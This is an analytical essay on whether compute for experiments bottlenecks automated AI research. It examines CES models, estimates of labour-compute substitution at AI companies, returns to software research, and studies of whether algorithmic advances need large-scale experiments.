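If a company's total compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, E stays the same. OpenAI's research spending in 2024 would have paid for at most about 1,000 experiments costing 1% as much as the GPT-4.5 training run. A company with ten times the chips and a training run ten times as large could still run only about 1,000 experiments at 1% of that run's cost.

This largely removes the historical mismatch. Davidson guesses that E has fallen slightly or stayed about level over the past decade, while labour has grown perhaps a hundredfold, or tenfold after adjusting for quality and duplicated work. If both inputs mattered equally ten years ago and ρ is −0.4, 1% more labour today would still raise the pace by 0.28%, which is less than the gain from 1% more experiments but still substantial. The rise in compute spending also makes sense, because companies must buy more chips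 just to keep E constant as their training runs grow.

Davidson replies in a Forethought note that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it has not.

The strength of this argument depends on how far E fell, and Davidson himself is unsure about that. Suppose labour grew tenfold over the past decade and ρ is −0.4. If E halved, the formula still gives about 1.5 times as much research input as a decade ago. If E fell to a tenth, research input would drop by about 60%. Steady progress therefore counts heavily against the near-frontier view only if E fell a long way.

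Even with a constant E, though, the near-frontier view has a harder problem. Research input would have grown only 2.4-fold in ten years. If software efficiency doubled every eight months over that time, it grew more than 30,000-fold. For the percentage growth rate to stay constant with so little extra input, φ in the growth equation would have to be at least 0.92, which would mean that ideas were barely getting harder to find. The corresponding value of r is about 12, whereas most published estimates lie between 1 and 4. Someone who holds the view can accept this, but then loses an important part of the original argument, that research slows down once it reaches the ceiling. Research would instead continue at nearly the same speed for a long time afterward.

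Greenblatt doubts that the scale of the largest current run is especially important. Companies want AI of a certain capability and don't mind what scale it takes. Automated researchers could aim for a smaller final run and do many experiments close to that size. He estimates that they might give up about three orders of magnitude of training compute, or a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research at the smaller scale went much faster, they would soon make up the loss. Davidson agrees that this might work. Greenblatt also notes that a very strict near-frontier view would imply that all past discoveries are useless for future models, yet developers still use the transformer.

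Davidson's best counterexamples are methods that appeared only after models became fairly capable, such as training from human feedback, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. He asks whether researchers could have developed these by running any number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, which may be too weak for the experiments to show anything. Small tests could then be enough to make a known method more efficient but useless for discovering what the next generation of models can do. This matters a great deal because Whitfill and Wu find σ close to zero when they measure compute in frontier-sized experiments.

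### A company of slow researchers

Greenblatt offers a thought experiment for people who expect automation to make little difference. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies, each with a total of 10 million chip-years of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
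| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The different amounts of time represent different speeds of thought. AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers that each think 50 times as fast as a person, and SlowCorp represents one whose people think 50 times more slowly than people at NormalCorp.

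Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar jump in speed and a larger one in number of researchers, so he expects at least another tenfold gain, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would barely outperform NormalCorp has to explain why returns to labour fall so sharply at exactly the level of human researchers.

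The CES function can reproduce such a collapse. After Greenblatt's adjustment for the inefficiency of large teams, and ignoring quality, SlowCorp has about 155 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times more. With ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, SlowCorp is 37 times slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only 4 times faster. With ρ = −0.2, the factors are 23 and 7. In the Cobb-Douglas case, both factors are about 12. So SlowCorp can be much slower than NormalCorp even if there is a low limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress, as long as human researchers are already near the point where extra labour stops helping.

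Greenblatt thinks this would be a strange coincidence. Aliens with the same chips who think 50 times more slowly than people could tell the same story about their own companies, with NormalCorp in place of AutomatedCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help. We would need evidence about where the limits of research lie to know that humans are in a different position.

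Davidson thinks such evidence exists, because human researchers constantly ask for more compute, while aliens that slow would have more chips than they could use. But he doubts that extra compute would be worthless even to them, since they could have a program search thousands of network designs. He therefore thinks the slow-alien example is probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version of the formula, though not a decisive one.

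One reader of Greenblatt's post made a good objection to the comparison itself. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per employee, and nobody has developed research methods for that situation. A company that had always worked with so much compute and so little labour would have automated its searches and made its training runs far more parallel. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. Part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from unsuitable methods, and AutomatedCorp would not have a matching advantage. This makes the tenfold guess less useful as a starting point, although AutomatedCorp would have plenty of labour to adapt its own methods.

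### Alternatives to the CES function

In the CES function, either input can become the bottleneck. Greenblatt suggests that a one-sided version may be more realistic. More compute would always speed up research, if only because a company can run the same experiments at a larger scale. More labour would multiply the pace only up to some maximum, perhaps because researchers eventually cannot design their experiments any better. That maximum could be far above today's pace or very close to it. This model is harder to rule out from the history of AI than the simple CES function, because more compute stays useful however much there already is. Greenblatt finds the structure somewhat plausible but doubts that the maximum is as low as ten times today's pace.

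Experiments may also have to run in sequence. If each test depends on the result of the last, extra chips and researchers do not remove the waiting time. Davidson sketched this by making the pace of progress proportional to log(1000 + √(L × E)), where L is labour and E is the number of near-frontier experiments. This formula gives some progress even without any research, so log(1000) must be subtracted. A hundredfold increase in labour then raises the pace 7.3-fold if √(L × E) is 100 today, 3.5-fold if it is 1,000, and slightly less than twofold if it is 10,000. Davidson rejects the model as a general account because it implies that expanding research in any science eventually becomes pointless, which has never happened. He still expects waiting for results to slow research to some extent.

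Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, gives the most developed version of this idea in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes that effective research input is either the raw amount of labour, chips and other inputs or the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine, whichever is smaller. If current tools could handle ten times today's research effort, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise the pace at most tenfold, and most of the new researchers would repeat one another's work.

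This limit exists even if labour can replace compute completely, so a high σ does not guarantee a short window. However, the tools can improve, and Trammell expects explosive growth to survive unchanged if they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow. If they improve more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology as a whole, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If they improve more slowly than technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI workers can copy each other's full context and share experiment logs instantly, so the switch from human to automated research could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. His limit also concerns the number of researchers, so researchers with better judgement could speed up progress without more parallel work.

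Research can show diminishing returns to labour even when it needs no experiments or chips. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who must learn what others have discovered before they can add something new. As the number of researchers grows, each spends more time catching up, and progress grows with the square root of their number. A hundred times as many researchers therefore make progress ten times as fast, as in the Cobb-Douglas case with α = 0.5. Anyone who observed this pattern in an AI company could easily mistake it for a shortage of compute.

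A last alternative replaces the CES function with an equation in the style of Jones's growth models:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (A^κ × K)^a × (A^η × L)^b

K and L stand for a fixed stock of chips and the AI workers it could run with today's software. Better software multiplies their productivity by A^κ and A^η respectively. The exponents a and b determine how much compute and labour contribute. With the hardware fixed, the powers of A combine, and growth becomes explosive if φ + aκ + bη exceeds 1. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and η is 1. Growth is then explosive for any φ above 0 if better software proportionally reduces the compute an experiment needs (κ = 1), but φ has to be above 0.5 if useful experiments always have to grow with the frontier (κ = 0).

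In this model, a hundredfold increase in labour immediately raises the pace by a factor of 100^b, or tenfold with b = 0.5. The pace has no ceiling only because the equation multiplies powers of the two inputs, which is the Cobb-Douglas assumption. The model usefully separates the effect of labour today from the way discoveries make later research more productive. But it is not evidence that labour can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu put a CES function inside the same equation.

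The value of b is uncertain too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for research in general, based on the share of US research spending that goes to labour. At that value, ignoring duplicated work, a hundredfold increase in labour would increase the pace of research 25-fold.

| Model | Pace with 100 times the labour and fixed compute, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| CES function with total experiment compute, ρ = −0.2 | 6 |
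| CES function with near-frontier experiments, ρ = −0.4 | 3.9 |
| One-sided bottleneck | Anything up to an unknown maximum |
| Experiments in sequence, Davidson's sketch | 1.9 to 7.3 |
| Limited parallel work, if tools can handle ten times today's effort | At most 10 |
| Researchers who must keep up with one another | 10 |
| Jones-style equation, b = 0.5 | 10 at first, then faster if the feedback is strong enough |
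| Jones-style equation, b = 0.7 | 25 at first, then faster if the feedback is strong enough |

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. But their model covers several sectors of the economy and lets higher output fund further research, so it does not describe a company with a fixed stock of chips.

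Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds chips fixed and finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations. In his model, AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and do them with less and less compute. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs, and he warns against reading it as a probability. More importantly for the bottleneck argument, his model counts only the chips that run AI workers as compute and explicitly leaves out experiment compute. The σ of 0.61 in his main calculation describes how easily one research task replaces another, so his finding that σ contributes little to the overall uncertainty has no bearing on whether thinking can replace experiments.

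## Estimates from the spending and hiring of AI companies

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers over the past decade, and how AI companies responded is some evidence about σ. Compute's share of research spending should have risen if labour and compute are substitutes, and fallen if they are complements.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used compute's share of research spending to check its assumption that σ between compute and scientists is 1. Whitfill and Wu later applied similar reasoning to leading AI companies and produced what they call a first estimate for frontier AI research. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, with one observation per company per year. They report 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25.

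### From prices to an estimate of σ

Suppose a company wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. It pays a wage w for each researcher and a price p for each unit of compute. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. Otherwise the company could move money from one to the other and do the same research for less. This means that

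(extra research from one more unit of compute) / (extra research from one more researcher) = p/w

With the CES function, the left side equals [α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^(−1/σ). Solving for K/L, the amount of compute per researcher, gives

K/L = [α/(1 − α)]^σ × (w/p)^σ

and taking logarithms turns this into the equation for a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + σ × ln[α/(1 − α)]

The last term is constant as long as α stays the same. The slope of the line is σ, so if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond with 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, so their estimate comes from changes within each company over time. They also assume that AI systems did no research labour before 2025, so L is the number of staff.

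In a second version, they replace raw compute with near-frontier experiments. The number a company can run is E = x × K/K_train, where K_train is its training compute and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are just as informative, x is 1,000. One such experiment costs p × K_train/x, so it becomes more expensive as training runs grow. The same steps now lead to

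ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(K_train)

The value of x affects only the constant. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, and compute per researcher must grow in proportion to training runs, regardless of chip prices. If σ is 1, K_train drops out and the two versions are identical.

### Two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they use raw compute, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they use near-frontier experiments instead. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes, while the second implies that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. With α = 0.5 and fixed compute, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research about 35 times faster if σ is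 2.58 and no faster if σ is 0.

They also calculate wider standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, to reflect their doubts about the data. These imply 95% ranges for σ of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. Davidson's preferred values correspond to a σ between 0.83 and 1, which falls between the two ranges.

An imaginary company shows how the same data can produce both answers. Its staff and wages stay constant while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the size of its training runs and its total research compute both grow 400-fold. Measured in raw compute, the price falls tenfold and compute per researcher rises 400-fold, which gives a σ of 2.6. But a near-frontier experiment now needs 400 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 40 times as much. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the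 40-fold rise in price, which gives a σ of 0.

Compute's share of spending rose in both versions. The rise is consistent with substitutes in the raw-compute version, where compute was getting cheaper, and with complements in the near-frontier version, where it was getting more expensive. The statistics cannot show whether researchers need computation as such or tests that grow in scale with the largest models.

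Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) | 27 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) | 16 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) | 23 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) | 11 |
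| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) | 27 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse influences | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) | 27 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates how robust the raw-compute version is. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ to 0.89, which is below 1 and therefore implies that the inputs are complements. With α = 0.5, that value implies a speed ceiling of about 325 times today's pace, whereas 2.58 implies no ceiling. The estimate for the years since 2020 is above 1, but its standard error is too large to rule out a value below 1.

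### How much the data can bear

Research compute is the weakest number in the study, because Whitfill and Wu did not have it for most companies and years. They estimated it for every company and every year as a third of the company's training compute, which they took from Epoch AI's database of notable models. The ratio comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

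The database counts only the training of published models, but OpenAI's "training" budget covered much more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's other research and development compute in 2024 was about nine times that of its final training runs, while Whitfill and Wu assume it was a third of that of the final runs. A reader who discussed the work with them online calculated that the research compute they attribute to OpenAI for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

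They replied that an error of this kind doesn't matter if it is the same every year. That is algebraically correct, since multiplying research compute by a constant changes only the constant in the equation. But the ratio of research compute to final training compute has probably not been constant. At the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from about one to more than four. OpenAI's ratio also seems to have changed quickly just after the study's period. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

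The assumption is much more damaging for the near-frontier version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this in a footnote and say that the estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption leaves almost nothing about experiments to measure. With K = K_train/3, the left side of their equation becomes ln(K_train) − ln(3) − ln(L), and ln(K_train) is also on the right. The estimate of σ then depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices after controlling for training compute, and a value near zero means that it hardly moved. The equation explains 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that comes from having training compute on both sides.

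The same problem undermines Whitfill and Wu's argument for preferring the near-frontier version. They reason that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation should not change σ, yet σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. When they first presented the results online, they said they would choose the near-frontier version for this reason if they had to, but that the logic was far from airtight. Because they calculated research compute from training compute, any error in one is also in the other, and adding training compute would change the estimate even if raw compute were the right measure.

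Better data on research compute could change both results a lot. Suppose the imaginary company's research compute had grown only 40-fold while the size of its training runs grew 400-fold, so that the number of near-frontier experiments fell to a tenth. The raw-compute σ would then be 1.6, and the near-frontier σ would be 0.62, close to the value from manufacturing.

The other inputs are imperfect too. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include sales and operations staff. If the share of researchers fell as these companies became more commercial, research labour grew more slowly than total headcount, and both estimates of σ are probably too low. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other companies and years, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes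 up 40% of total pay. They took compute prices from cloud rental rates and had to guess which chips each company was using.

Even with perfect data, the effect of falling compute prices would be hard to separate from other changes over the same period. From 2014 to 2024, compute got cheaper while training runs got larger and AI companies raised more money. Companies also learned that larger models work better, which would have led them to buy more compute per researcher at any price. In the CES function, this is a rise in α. The study holds each company's α constant, so it attributes the extra compute to falling prices and overestimates the raw-compute σ.

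Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such influences by using only the part of the relative price that local wages for skilled workers predict. Local wages affect what an AI company has to pay, but presumably not how its research works. The correction barely changed the results. However, it may not remove the shared trend, because local wages also rise over time. In the near-frontier version, local wages also predict the relative price only weakly.

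Software progress is a further problem for the raw-compute estimate. If better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, the price of useful compute has fallen faster than the price of chips. Readers raised this point, and Whitfill and Wu agreed that it would make the estimate wrong. For the imaginary company, σ would fall from 2.6 to about 1.3 if the changes took ten years and software efficiency doubled every eight months. The near-frontier estimate would stay the same because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training run in the same proportion.

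Whitfill and Wu agreed with another reader that the study treats all labour as alike. Like the estimates from manufacturing, it therefore provides little evidence about whether faster or more capable researchers could replace compute. Whitfill also accepted that σ might not be constant over time. If it starts above 1 and later falls below 1, software progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

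No better estimate has replaced theirs. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive" and say it is still unclear whether larger training runs require more experiment compute. A month later, Tadepalli still cited the 2025 study when explaining why experiments might be a bottleneck. Citing the study for that possibility is reasonable, but its near-zero σ follows so closely from an assumption that it is poor evidence of an actual bottleneck.

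### Using cost shares to estimate returns

Budgets can also help to estimate r, the returns to software research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill do this for OpenAI in an appendix to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. To measure how fast OpenAI's research input has grown, they combine the growth of its compute and staff, weighting each by its share of spending.

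Suppose a company spends $67 million on research compute and $33 million on researchers. Increasing both by 1% would cost $1 million and, if research has constant returns to scale, produce 1% more research input. Increasing only compute by 1% would cost $670,000. If the company has chosen its mix well, an extra dollar adds the same research input whether it is spent on compute or researchers, so this would produce 0.67% more research input. The share of spending on compute therefore equals the percentage gain from 1% more compute. In the CES function, that percentage is α at today's mix.

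The next step connects research input to software progress. In the growth equation from earlier sections, software grows at the rate

g_A = θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ

When φ is below 1, g_A stays constant only if research input F grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ × g_F = (1 − φ) × g_A, where g_F is the growth rate of F. Since r = λ/(1 − φ), r also equals g_A/g_F.

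Ho and Whitfill use data on OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They put the annual growth rate of software at 1.1, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. These are continuous rates, so software efficiency triples each year, compute grows 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. The compute share comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. That gives 59%, or about 75% after they add equity pay, count only research staff and include more kinds of research spending. They take the midpoint, 0.67:

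r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.1515

This comes to just over 0.95. Even if AI workers could replace every input to research, including experiment compute, software progress would fall just short of accelerating without limit.

The result is much lower if experiment compute stays fixed. In the Cobb-Douglas case, only the labour part of research input can then grow, so the number to compare with 1 is (1 − 0.67) × r, or about 0.32. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which then produces only about a third of another doubling in efficiency. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for several fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research input. Those central estimates are above 1, but a third of each is below 1.

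The compute share has little effect on r because OpenAI's compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. Raising it from 0.59 to 0.75 lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.93, but it lowers the result with fixed compute from 0.40 to 0.23. The growth rate of software is a larger source of uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at small scale to ten-fold a year for all the methods that go into a model. For the first stage at frontier scale, the estimates are 2.5-fold and three-fold.

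| Growth in software efficiency per year | r | r with fixed compute, Cobb-Douglas case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.66 |

So even the fastest of these estimates doesn't reach the threshold when compute is fixed. With a compute share of 0.67, r would have to be above 3 to reach it, which is near the top of the published range.

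Several other assumptions could change these numbers. The growth rate for compute is based on OpenAI's spending, but each dollar buys more computation every year. If the price of computation fell by a quarter annually, the true growth rate of compute would be about 1.6 and r would be about 0.82. OpenAI also benefits from research at universities, where staff and chips have probably grown more slowly. Counting that work would lower the growth of research input and raise r. The estimate of r would also be too low if software progress has sped up, because the formula assumes a constant growth rate.

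In their own calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple each year. This gives an r of exactly 1, whatever the cost shares are. They warn that research input is probably growing faster now that OpenAI uses much more compute to run AI workers, but they cannot include this effect without knowing what share of the budget goes to running them.

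The disagreement about near-frontier experiments also affects r. Suppose these experiments are the real input, and OpenAI has been able to run about the same number of them every year. Then staff was the only input that grew while software tripled each year, which would mean that additional labour had been very productive, and r rises from 0.95 to about 3.9. In the Cobb-Douglas case with fixed compute, the value becomes 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. However, Cobb-Douglas assumes a σ of 1, whereas Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of about 0 for near-frontier experiments. At that value, extra labour would have contributed nothing, so the steady progress is hard to explain.

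### When cost shares mislead

Cost shares equal these percentage gains only if a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at a steady price, which AI companies often can't. If a company would pay the market price for more chips but has to wait a year for them, its compute share is lower than the value of compute to its research. If it has plenty of chips but can't find good researchers, its compute share is too high. Cunningham and colleagues say that when companies fail to minimise costs, the shares still reflect what they believe about the value of each input. That is true of a company that misjudges its needs, but not of one that can't buy the inputs it wants.

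In the online discussion of the 2025 study, a reader guessed that Anthropic would do research 1.5 times as fast with twice the researchers, but only 1.18 times as fast with twice the chips. By those guesses, labour is about 2.5 times as important as compute at the margin, so Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The reader thought it actually spent about 0.28 times as much, a ninefold discrepancy. Whitfill answered that the best available figures, those for OpenAI, give a ratio of 0.7, which reduces the discrepancy to about 3.5-fold.

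The reader's numbers are guesses, and Anthropic may know better. But the discrepancy could plausibly be real, for two reasons. A company that doubles its staff in a year has to train and manage the newcomers, so an additional researcher costs more than the salary. Large buyers of chips may get discounts, so an additional chip may cost them less than an estimate based on rental prices. Whitfill said that he and Wu hoped to account for such prices in later work, and that data on Nvidia's bulk discounts would help. If these costs changed over the decade, they would also distort the estimates of σ.

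Other companies' accounts show similar shares for compute. Epoch AI's breakdown puts it at about 75% for MiniMax and 71% for Z.ai, but both figures include final training runs, so the share for experiments alone is lower. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an older estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

If the share is about two thirds, α is higher than the 0.5 that Davidson uses, and every speed ceiling is lower. At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.7 times today's pace, and at ρ = −0.2 it falls from 32 to 7.4 times. But a single year's budget can't be used to estimate ρ. It measures the effect of a small change at today's mix of inputs, and a company with a thousand times more labour would have a very different mix. The share would stay the same at that new mix only in the Cobb-Douglas case.

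The share of research spending that goes to running AI workers could also indicate how much they contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, is worth roughly as much as running 15–30% more AI workers. In their calibration, AI progress accelerates on its own only if each additional point raises total research effort by at least 15%. AI workers would then have to account for at least half of research spending if a point is worth 30% more workers, and close to all of it if a point is worth 15% more. No company has published that share.

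## Tests of whether discoveries need large experiments

Spending data can't show whether researchers need near-frontier experiments or just chips in general. That depends on whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which researchers can test directly. If they usually do, a company can run a thousand tests at a thousandth of the size for the price of one large test. A big automated workforce would then have plenty to do, and cognitive labour could replace much of the experiment compute. If a method's value shows only in large runs, most of the extra workers would be waiting for the few large runs the company can afford.

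### Sorting past advances by scale

Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory studied the history of language models to see whether discoveries need large experiments. Their paper, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), calls an advance compute-independent if its benefit appears in small models and persists in larger ones, and compute-dependent if small models gain little from it or get worse.

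The group compared successive models within families such as GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek, hoping that training data would differ less within a family than between families. If a method appeared in both small and large models, they took this as a sign that it was compute-independent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, then estimates the gain from each method, mostly using experiments from the publication that introduced it. The gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given quality, divided by the compute the new method needs.

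| Advance | What it does | Estimated gain in training | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a text in parallel | 20–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each word | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Lets each word draw on only some of the earlier words | 4.8–7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the finished model runs | 1 | Dependent |
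| Rotary embeddings | Represent the order of words | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.67 | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Uses the chip's memory better | 1, but 2–4 times faster | Independent |

The largest gains are all in the compute-dependent class. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to that class, which seems too high even using the table's estimates. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to divide them on a logarithmic scale, and the midpoints of the estimates then give a share of about 88%.

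The group also ran its own tests on a scaled-down version of GPT-2. Josephson describes a model with about 165 million parameters, but the paper reports two models, with about 50 million and 110 million. The researchers trained each model for 50,000 steps with one method changed at a time, and measured how soon the modified model matched the unmodified model's final error.

| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
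|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Josephson's headline 3.5-fold gain from compute-independent methods comes from the smaller model. On the larger model the gain was only 1.8-fold, although a compute-independent gain should by definition stay about the same. The two compute-dependent methods did better on the larger model, as the theory predicts, but neither beat the unmodified version.

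The published numbers are also not quite consistent. On the larger model, sparse attention ended with a clearly lower error than the unmodified version, and lower than layer normalisation. By the paper's own definition, its gain should therefore be above 1, but the published figure is 0.96. The tests also covered only two model sizes, which differ by a factor of about two, so they can provide only weak evidence of a trend.

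Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that their models were far smaller than current ones and that they stopped some runs before the models finished learning. They measured errors in predicting text, not useful abilities. They also held training data fixed and left out everything developers do after the first stage of training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. These gaps are serious because much recent progress has come from those areas. Josephson notes that work in these areas often uses smaller models but many experiments, so its need for compute may be quite different.

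### Why progress looks faster at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) studied the same question with better-controlled experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had found that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance, and the MIT group tried to trace this gain to particular innovations. They ran ablations on a small modern Transformer, replacing one component at a time with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed.

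Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so their benefits partly overlap. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that their three methods reinforce one another, but the combined gain of 3.48 is slightly less than the product of the separate gains, 3.65, so these benefits overlap slightly too.

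Including other studies' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenization brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

To find it, the MIT group trained models of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results:

L − 1.9 = B × C^(−a)

L is the model's error in predicting text, 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can avoid, C is training compute and B is a constant. A larger exponent a means that a design improves faster with more compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's lead widens as both get more compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy quality target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. On the fitted curves, this ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the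 Transformer's compute.

A Transformer without four of the main refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version. Those refinements therefore seem to help by a similar factor at every scale, and a researcher can test them on tiny models. Unfortunately they contribute little. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and get

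352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. The factor of 3.7 comes from adopting the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, and the factor of 2.6 covers everything else. The first two gains depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms.

This is 2.1-fold progress a year along the frontier. For someone who trained only small models of 10^16 operations throughout, the total gain was about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues read this work as showing yearly rates of 2.5-fold at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale, which roughly match total gains of 22,000-fold and 76-fold over 11 years. In both versions, much of the apparently steady stream of discoveries came from companies using more compute on a few old ones.

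The size of the effect is very uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI described an earlier version of the extrapolation, which stretched over five orders of magnitude, as "heroic". Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% can move the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 operations. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The direction of the result is more reliable, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation the group tried.

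### A contest and a company short of chips

The public contest to speed up the training of GPT-2-scale models is evidence that discoveries don't need large experiments. Contributors compete to reach a fixed quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The target is a model from 2019, so individuals can afford to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to reach GPT-2's quality fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and they attribute this to algorithmic progress. That is about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as their figure for the frontier, even though the scale never grew.

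Several things could explain the difference from the MIT results. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, whereas contestants gain from anything that saves time, including code that makes better use of a particular chip. Contestants also tune everything to one target and can use improvements made after 2023. The program they started from was written to be easy to read, so some of the early speed-up came from fixing known inefficiencies. Still, a 700-fold gain is hard to reconcile with the view that small-scale research soon runs out of useful things to find.

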